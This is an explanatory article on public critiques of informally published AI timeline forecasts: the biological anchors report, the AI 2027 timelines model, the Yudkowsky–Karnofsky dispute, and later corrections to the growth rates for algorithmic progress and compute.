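# Public critiques of informally published AI timeline models and the errors they found

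## How AI timeline models work and how they are published

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over years, such as a 10% chance by one date and a 50% chance by a later one. Many of these forecasts rely on a timeline model, a calculation that turns estimates of computing power, AI performance and the pace of research into dates.

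Several influential timeline models appeared as drafts, websites or blog posts rather than in journals, and other writers criticized them publicly. Two drew especially detailed criticism. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) released what is now called the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presented the AI 2027 timelines model, published with the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The model supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in 2027.

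### The common recipe

The two models differ in almost every detail, but their authors followed the same steps. They chose a milestone, estimated how far current AI is from it and how fast AI is approaching it, and ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, whose time horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. If, for example, the milestone requires a time horizon of one working month, or 160 hours, the time horizon must grow 640-fold, which takes a little over nine doublings. At one doubling every 4.5 months, their central estimate, the milestone is about 42 months away.

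Nobody knows the doubling time precisely, though. Lifland and Jurkovic gave it an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, so the same nine doublings could take anywhere from two to seven years across that range. The program therefore draws a doubling time at random from the range, draws the other uncertain inputs the same way, and computes a date. It repeats this many times, and the collected dates form the forecast. When Lifland tested revisions to the model in May 2025, he ran 5,000 simulations for each and warned that the shifts in the median were still imprecise by a month or two.

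Most inputs in the AI 2027 model follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve suited to quantities that could be several times larger or smaller than expected. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, so a range of 1 to 48 months has a median of 6.9 months rather than the midpoint of 24.5.

Random draws capture only the uncertainty that a forecaster enters. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this complaint about the biological anchors report in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered the pace of hardware price declines and of efficiency gains as single values.

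*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind AI 2027, includes a model with only three inputs. The model starts with the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding today and assumes that the amount by which this factor exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, puts today's factor at 2 and treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The excess is therefore 1 under his estimate and 0.04 at the lower bound, a difference of more than four doublings.

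### The biological anchors report

Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She told Filan (2021), in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that this would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether this could plausibly happen within 10 to 20 years, with a probability in the tens of percent. If so, it would move more money towards AI risk and spend it on more specific bets.

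She estimated the year when somebody could afford the computation to train one model that would bring about the economic change if copied and deployed everywhere, and used that year as a proxy for the date of the change. She told Filan that the change could come sooner if a collection of specialised systems brought it about first, or later if developers lacked the right training data.

To estimate the distance, Cotra began with the human brain. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 floating point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) per second. His central argument is that the brain has roughly 10^15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second and does one to ten operations each time. Cotra assumed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need ten times as many FLOP per second as the brain, partly because human designs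 tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

That figure covers running the model. Training takes far more computation, and the amount cannot be calculated directly from that figure. Cotra therefore spread her probability over six "anchors", ranging from the computation in one human childhood to that in all of animal evolution. This choice became the most disputed part of the report. Her combined estimate of the training requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

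Cotra then estimated when developers could afford the required computation. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, works through the figures. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a mid-range requirement of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone could pay. But Cotra expected chips to get cheaper, companies to spend more, and algorithmic progress to reduce the computation needed for the same performance. She drew one curve for the falling cost of training and another for what developers would be willing to spend. The forecast date is where the curves cross.

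Forecasters often combine these trends into effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by how much more efficiently current methods use it than older ones did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that each year the computation used in leading training runs grows 3.6-fold and the efficiency of training methods grows 3-fold. Astral Codex Ten reproduces these figures, which together imply that effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year.

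According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 10% probability by 2031 and nearly 80% by the end of the century. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her estimates from the model as about 15% by 2036, with a median around 2050.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The narrower milestone here is a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's more precise definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer.

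They forecast its arrival in two ways. One was to extend METR's time-horizon trend, as in the example above. Some have complained that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, relies too much on straight lines on graphs. The group replied in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start.

The model departs from the straight line in two ways. First, it allows for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In their version each doubling takes 10% less time, so one of 4.5 months is followed by one of 4.05 months and then one of about 3.6. Second, the model includes a research speed-up factor, which is how many times faster AI research proceeds with AI help than without it. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress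 8.5 times faster, and the model phases in part of that gain before such a coder exists.

These two accelerations make the forecast much earlier. Lifland thought METR's tests were easier than real work in several respects, so he required a time horizon of ten working years on them. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, which would end in 2031 at a steady 4.5 months each. His median from this method was August 2027.

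The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has scored both people and AI systems. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach a score that beats about 95% of human attempts, then added the time needed to cross seven gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as working on large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the seven gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The model then shortens this total using the research speed-up factor.

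Much of this depends on judgement. For the feedback gap, Lifland estimated 6 months, Jurkovic 3 months and FutureSearch's forecasters 18.3 months. Lifland used the AI model o3-mini to multiply several guessed ranges, and kept the resulting range because it seemed roughly right. He still gave this method more weight than extending the trend because he preferred to model the gaps explicitly.

The April 2025 results were as follows, with the median year first and the 80% interval in brackets:

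| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall, allowing for factors outside the models | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The year 2027 was one of the most likely single years in every model-based forecast, but the distributions have long tails, so their medians are later than their peaks. Lifland's overall median was three years later than the date in the scenario's title.

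### How the authors released them

Cotra posted her report on LessWrong, a discussion forum, on 18 September 2020, as a folder of documents with a model written in Python. In the post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked for feedback and warned that "there may well be some errors in the report". She also asked readers not to share its key graphics on social media, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The main text was 169 pages long. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a later summary, gave the length as over 200 pages with appendices and noted that the report was "still just a draft".

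The draft got some review before it came out. Cotra mentions an internal review process, and David Roodman wrote comments in April 2020, five months before the release. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his comments were later added to a folder of public reviews.

The AI 2027 model appeared on the scenario's website, with its code. Lifland and Jurkovic have since edited the page. Lifland added a revised forecast in May 2025, and correction notes and a link to a replacement model followed in December. A copy on the Alignment Forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, keeps the original wording of passages that the website has since amended.

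In peer review, a journal or conference picks experts to read a paper before accepting it, and an editor can reject it. Neither model needed an editor's approval. Most of the scrutiny came after release, from people who chose to examine the models and could run the code. Whether referees would have caught more errors is a separate question.

### Five kinds of error

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative, but that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable. Critics of the two models have used the word "error" for quite different things. The division below separates these uses for convenience and is not an established taxonomy.

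- A coding mistake: the program computes something other than what its authors intended. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged one in December 2025, in the formula for the research speed-up factor.
- A wrong input: the code works, but better data contradict a number that goes into it, such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.
- An unsupported structural assumption: the trouble lies in the form of the calculation, for instance in the decision to let growth accelerate, and replacing one number will not fix it.
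- A figure or text that misdescribes the model: the calculation may be fine, but readers come away with the wrong idea of it. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic apologised for the confusion caused by using "time horizon" in two senses, one of which compares AI with top experts while the other does not.
- A forecast that proved wrong: the milestone arrives well before or after the dates the model favoured.

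It matters a good deal whether the authors agreed that something was a mistake. A coding mistake is usually easy to settle, because the authors know what they meant to compute and anyone can check what the program does. Disputes about structural assumptions are harder to settle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's whole approach, and Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism seemed aimed at assumptions Cotra's report explicitly avoids. Because Yudkowsky's judgement is contested, counting it as an error he found would mean taking his side.

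A wrong forecast is weak evidence that the model behind it is flawed. Cotra's model gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so its arrival that year would not prove the model wrong. A correct forecast is also weak evidence that a model is sound, because a model with a bug can predict the right year if another mistake offsets the bug. Lifland and Jurkovic's AI 2027 forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no serious supply-chain disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. If one of those happens and 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, the missed date will be weak evidence of an error in their arithmetic.

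## The dispute over anchoring AI dates to biology

The six anchors are alternative estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. In the third part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) derived each estimate from a quantity in biology and gave it a probability of being about right. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no such quantity can help predict when transformative AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky replied, and the argument was still going in 2026.

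### The six anchors and their weights

Three of the anchors start from the computation of the human brain and differ only in the training horizon. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of a model is doing better than another. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the range with a slot machine, where the player learns the result in a second, and a new company, where the founder may wait ten years. Cotra's formula multiplies three terms:

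training computation = computation per second × seconds per training example × number of training examples

Her central figure for the first term is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. The number of examples depends on how many parameters the model has, which are the numbers that training adjusts. She expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain. From existing AI systems she estimated that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, or roughly 6.5 × 10^14 in this case. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the product is about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Her full calculation drew each input from a range and gave a median of about 10^38 FLOP.

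Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every word, and it may pick up most useful skills that way. But she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection probably shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training for it might need equally long horizons.

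One of her examples shows how much the average horizon depends on guesswork. In it, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%.

The human lifetime anchor starts from a brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, for example, trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since nobody had built a transformative model with them. This raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

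For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that a model needs only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, but has a training horizon of 1 to 32 years. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. Each parameter would have to do millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in existing networks.

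The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of humanity's ancestors. Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at any time and by 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal. The last two figures are for nematodes, tiny worms that she treated as typical of those ancestors.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
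| Brain, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain, medium horizon (17 minutes to 1.7 weeks) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain, long horizon (1.7 weeks to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She put 80% on the long-horizon amount of compute or less being enough for transformative AI, though she could see how someone else might say a third. She put 90% on the evolution amount or less. She had already assigned 65% to the four anchors that require the least compute, so by subtraction the long-horizon anchor got 15% and the evolution anchor got 10%. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchor amounts was enough.

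### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky (2021) wrote his critique, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, as a dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The last forecaster, a character called OpenPhil, defends Cotra's report.

The dialogue begins with earlier attempts to date AI from biology. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010, and therefore expected strong AI around then. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calculated that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023. Around 2006 someone on the internet estimated that evolution had used roughly 10^43 operations, and concluded that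 AGI was a long way off.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead, as Cotra did in 2020 with a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky conceded that past failures justify scepticism about a new argument but don't refute it, so he needed a reason why all these attempts should fail.

Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for a comparison to be informative. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this would be absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. He thought comparing computation looked reasonable only because people know much less about how a brain or a future AGI uses it.

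He argued that the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available hardware, but they have no usable graph for the other two, and biology does not supply one.

He also thought the resulting errors would mostly be overestimates, because the best known way to build a mind should need less computation as knowledge accumulates. Someone in 2006 who knew of no better method than re-running evolution would have overestimated the computation required. In Yudkowsky's view, Cotra was repeating this mistake with gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. He expected researchers to find a quite different approach well before they could afford to train her enormous model.

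The OpenPhil character answers that the model already includes algorithmic progress, since it assumes the required computation halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that, at that rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The techniques of 2006, given 50 times as much computation, should therefore match anything AI could do in 2021. He did not believe this, because researchers in 2006 were just beginning to train networks of more than a few layers.

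### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky objected that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the report. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character OpenPhil calls the use of gradient descent a key assumption. But Karnofsky quoted passages in which Cotra said her dates could still be useful if transformative AI came by a very different path. Once developers can afford to train the very large model she described, somebody may well have built transformative AI that way or a cheaper way. On this reading, the calculation gives a soft upper bound on the date, which would still hold if researchers found a better method and got there sooner.

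Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He replied that the bound holds only if the very large model would work at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that a fairly similar design would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten attributed AI's improvement since 2020 largely to computation and found that the relationship between computation and performance had mostly held.

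Karnofsky's reading fits the structure of the calculation better than it fits Cotra's use of the result. She discussed reasons why the model's dates might be too late, such as methods that need less computation, and reasons why they might be too early, such as delays from testing and regulation. She weighed these informally and recommended treating the output as a rough central estimate. So Yudkowsky was wrong to say that she assumed today's methods would be used, but he was entitled to criticize a median of around 2050 as her estimate of the date.

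Karnofsky thought that past forecasts fitted Platt's law only loosely. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who had drawn on the same report had medians of 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast that strong AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Most people at the time thought it was nowhere close, so he argued that the forecast would look impressive if strong AI arrived between 2025 and 2040. This weakens the argument from past failures, but it relies on AI arriving within a few decades, which was in dispute.

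Karnofsky also did not share Yudkowsky's confidence that a new approach would take over by 2040. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. Approaches had changed more often before 2012, but he thought this was probably because AI was making less progress then. But he agreed that someone with independent reasons to expect AI soon should not move their predicted date later because of Cotra's report.

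### Whether the extreme anchors matter

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say how far off the forecast was. In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, because most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But he defended much of the method. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that a version based only on the brain and a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same answer.

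Cotra's weights support him about the median. The three anchors that require the least compute have 35% of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore roughly the same as the median of the medium-horizon anchor alone.

The extreme anchors still affect the probability of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, which is what Open Philanthropy most wanted to know. That probability comes largely from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and the high-compute anchors cannot offset it.

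In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander tested the model's sensitivity by changing the weights and several other inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so the overall shift shows little about the anchors on their own. The post also reports that the anchors' results differed widely. Four gave dates between 2030 and 2070, while the long-horizon and evolution anchors implied that transformative AI would probably not arrive this century.

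His 2026 review also rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet transformative. This reasoning confuses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of a task, with Cotra's training horizon, which concerns feedback during training. Cotra expected some skills learned over short horizons to carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had a training horizon of about 2 minutes, although games last about 20. If a system trained largely on predicting the next word can complete tasks that take hours, that is some evidence for short training horizons.

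### The nematode argument

A critic replying to Alexander on LessWrong saw the evolution anchor as a sign that the whole method had lost contact with reality. The critic noted that nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in this anchor and argued that what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved. Cotra had kept the figure anyway. Averaging several estimates only helps if the process that produces them is sound, and the critic saw the nematode figure as evidence that this process was not.

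The figure of 90% makes an assumption look like a finding. By Cotra's rough numbers, the world's nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP per second and the world's people about 7 × 10^24, which is nearly as much. She based the calculation on nematodes because there were far fewer humans for most of evolutionary history, while the number of tiny animals had probably stayed about the same. She also said that she had spent the least time on this anchor and that more research could easily improve it. (Alexander's 2026 review gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is 10,000 times her figure.)

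A stronger version of the objection is that the amount of computation that happened during evolution is a poor guide to the amount needed to produce intelligence. Animal populations grew as large as their habitats allowed, and Cotra herself thought they were far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need. She accepted this point but chose not to lower the figure, partly because she might have missed other computational requirements and partly to keep the report simple.

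The other anchors are not necessarily as bad. The medium-horizon estimate, which has three times the weight, depends on the computation of the human brain and on how existing AI systems learn, not on nematodes. To discredit it, a critic would have to attack one of those inputs or return to Yudkowsky's general objection to comparing brains with AI.

### Reasoning at run time

Yudkowsky had expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander saw no such change by 2026, though he identified a jump in time horizons around 2024, when AI companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Such reasoning uses more computation when an AI system runs, while Cotra's model counts only the computation used to train it. Alexander considered the jump too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

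The LessWrong reply called this exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Its author estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress had still sped up. If the estimate is right, training computation had become a worse guide to what AI can do. The author conceded that the change felt smaller than the move to transformers, the network design behind GPT-3. A commenter added that run-time computation soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace training.

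Yudkowsky's wording gives this reading some support. He predicted an approach that would use computing power in a different way, as run-time reasoning does. His example of a possible advance, mixture-of-experts, was also fairly modest. That technique trains smaller networks in pieces and combines them.

But Cotra had described something close to run-time reasoning. She suggested that researchers might train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a complex decision, and then train the model to reproduce the result. She listed this as one way to use a short training horizon for a problem that seems to need a long one. Within her framework, run-time reasoning is therefore a reason to give more weight to the anchors that require less training compute. The companies also added it to large networks trained by gradient descent, the approach that Yudkowsky had expected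 to stall, so it is at most a partial success for his prediction.

If current forecasts are roughly right, Yudkowsky was correct that Cotra's date was too late, but his reasons have held up less well. Alexander traced most of the error to her underestimate of algorithmic progress, which she could have corrected while keeping every anchor. Yudkowsky came close to identifying this problem with his test of 2006 techniques, which suggested that methods had improved far more than 50-fold. But he concluded that no single rate could describe such progress, and did not propose a higher one.

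Astral Codex Ten gives him credit for a different argument, that AI was likely before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or researchers would have three decades to find something better. So far the first possibility looks closer to the truth. This argument holds even if comparisons with biology have some value.

### What a referee could have asked Cotra to change

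Cotra could not have answered Yudkowsky's main objection by revising the report. A referee who agreed with him would have had to recommend rejecting it, while one who agreed with Karnofsky could have accepted it with the biological anchors unchanged.

A careful referee might have caught some slips in the text. Cotra wrote that the long-horizon range starts at 8.8 hours and has a median of about one year. Her range was spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so if it ran from 8.8 hours to 32 years, its median would be about two months. Her median fits a range that starts at 1.7 weeks, where the medium range ends. In an example about learning video games, she assumed a model with 3 × 10^9 parameters but wrote 10^11 in the formula. Her answer of 2 × 10^25 FLOP matches the smaller number. Both results match the correct inputs, so the mistakes were probably confined to the text.

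*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected criticisms of the evolution anchor and their likely effects. Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere had pointed out that re-running evolution would also require simulating an environment for the animals. Sempere's estimates of the computation this would take started at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and even the higher ones were too small to noticeably change a total of 10^41 FLOP. Another critic imagined simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which would take 10^60 FLOP.

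The estimate is also subject to a selection effect, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Earth may therefore have been lucky, and Ege Erdil thought this could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy that Earth receives from the Sun to estimate their own upper bound of about 2 × 10^40, one fifth of Cotra's figure.

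A referee could reasonably have asked Cotra to discuss the missing environment, but these estimates give no agreed figure for it. A higher figure would hardly have changed the forecast, because the evolution anchor already put transformative AI beyond this century in most cases. The weight given to that anchor mattered more. Marius Hobbhahn proposed cutting it from 10% to 3% because evolution is an inefficient way to search, and moving the difference to anchors that require less compute would have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

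The most useful request a referee could have made was for Cotra to raise the probability of short training horizons over time. She thought that researchers would need time to develop ways of shortening the horizon, so a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would include this change, but she kept the probabilities fixed. A referee could have asked for it without disputing any of her assumptions, and it would have moved the forecast earlier.

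## The growth rates that moved the biological-anchors date

The anchors describe only how much computation a transformative model would need. The date also depends on Cotra's growth rates for prices, spending and algorithms, and her figure for algorithmic progress was far below later estimates.

### How Cotra estimated algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and bigger training runs usually arrive together, so researchers need a way to separate their effects. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI compares how much training computation an old method and a new one need to reach the same capability. If the new method needs a third as much, its compute efficiency gain is 3. This gain is the efficiency term in effective compute.

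In notes reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They took six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that set a new standard in image recognition in 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Across the six models, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved by 68% a year.

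Cotra had some supporting evidence from outside image recognition. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. She also knew of a 2013 study by Grace covering six fields, but it mostly predated deep learning and she did not examine it in detail. Someone familiar with its results told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

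She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. Researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come from work on other tasks. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She settled on a halving time of two to three years, or an improvement of 26% to 41% a year. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the rate upward instead.

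Epoch AI now estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3-fold a year, or 200%, while Alexander gives Cotra's rate as 30%. He attributes the difference mainly to the choice of AlexNet as the benchmark. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while many such improvements were still available for the most advanced AI systems.

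On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's downward adjustment explains less than a third of the gap between her growth rate and 200% a year. Without the adjustment, she would have used 68%. The fastest trend in her notes would have given about 90%, so no reading of the evidence she cited would have produced 200%.

### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, also for Open Philanthropy. It accounts for AI speeding up its own development. As AI systems become able to do more tasks, they take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, and their success attracts more investment. Davidson assumed that AI able to do every economic task would need 10^36 FLOP of training with 2022 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need one ten-thousandth as much. Alexander reports that the change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

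Davidson also assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year. John Crox's 2025 *Takeoff speeds update* replaced this and other inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander's summary, effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Crox himself gives about 12-fold for the data and 2.5-fold for Davidson's model.

The difference between 10.7 and 12 comes from Epoch AI's data on physical computation, the number of operations performed in training. Crox noticed that Epoch's separate estimates for growth in spending and hardware efficiency, 2.6-fold and 1.35-fold a year, multiply to only about 3.5-fold, while its headline figure for growth in physical computation was 4.6-fold.

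Alexander's figure of 3.6 for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected looks like a slip, because he first uses the same number for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical computation. Crox's figure of 2.5 is easier to check. The settings he lists for Davidson's model imply that physical computation grows about 1.9-fold a year, and algorithmic progress of 30% brings the total to roughly 2.5-fold.

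Alexander also says that Epoch AI's numbers moved Davidson's date to 2030. But Crox changed the amount of computation required as well as the growth rates, and he reported the effect of each change:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of AI able to do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower computation requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

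Crox starts from 2040 rather than Alexander's 2043. His overall estimate of about 2030 comes from separate scenarios calculated in a spreadsheet. The central scenario slows the growth of computation and algorithms to allow for limits on money and researchers, and puts full automation in 2027 or 2028. An aggressive scenario gives 2026 and a conservative one gives 2035.

Crox called the new growth rates uncontroversial and the lower requirement more debatable. To derive the requirement, he estimated that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% automation to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A system at 2.5% therefore needs a little over five more, which puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, or 5,000 times less than Davidson assumed.

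Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. His best evidence was METR's finding that AI systems scored about as well on RE-Bench as human researchers given four hours. He also had to estimate o1's size from OpenAI's price for using it. The result does not depend much on the 2.5%, since a starting point of 1% gives about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. It depends more on the six orders of magnitude, which Davidson estimated partly from how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Crox's conservative scenario used eight orders of magnitude and a starting point of 1%, which raised the requirement to 10^35 FLOP.

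The growth rates explain roughly half of the move from 2040 to 2030, as Crox himself says, and a judgement about existing AI systems explains much of the rest.

Crox also chose his growth rate for research effort to match Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress. Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth in research effort, with each doubling of effort producing 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept that relationship and raised the growth in effort to 2.4-fold a year, which makes efficiency grow about 3-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He had no separate measurement of research effort to support the 2.4 figure.

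The update attracted little notice at first. One commenter complained that it had received a tenth as many upvotes as a recent fictional scenario about an AI takeover.

### What the growth rates do to a date

A simplified calculation shows how much these rates matter. It is an illustration and does not reproduce either model. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose that transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute, or 10^35 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, then:

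years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

The table compares Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson expected with Crox's figure for Davidson's model. The middle rows change only algorithmic progress. The last row uses the full growth rate that each writer took from Epoch AI's data, 10.7-fold for Alexander and 12-fold for Crox.

| Assumption | Years, starting from 3.6-fold growth | Years, starting from 2.5-fold growth |
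|---|---|---|
| Original rates, with algorithms improving 30% a year | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving, unadjusted | 18.0 | 23.5 |
| Algorithms improving 3-fold a year | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| All rates updated | 11.7 | 11.1 |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year from 2020 gives a date of 2050, close to Cotra's median, while 3.6-fold growth gives about 2042. The closer match for 2.5 is another reason to suspect that 3.6 is a slip, but a weak one, because Cotra did not assume constant growth.

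The share of the error due to algorithmic progress depends on which column is used. With Alexander's numbers, correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years, which fits his view that Cotra and Davidson were close to right about spending and the price of computation. With Crox's numbers, correcting algorithmic progress alone shortens the wait from 30.2 years to 15.8, while correcting only the growth of physical computation, from 1.9-fold to 4-fold a year, shortens it to 16.8. The forecast of physical computation was therefore a second large error, at least in Davidson's model.

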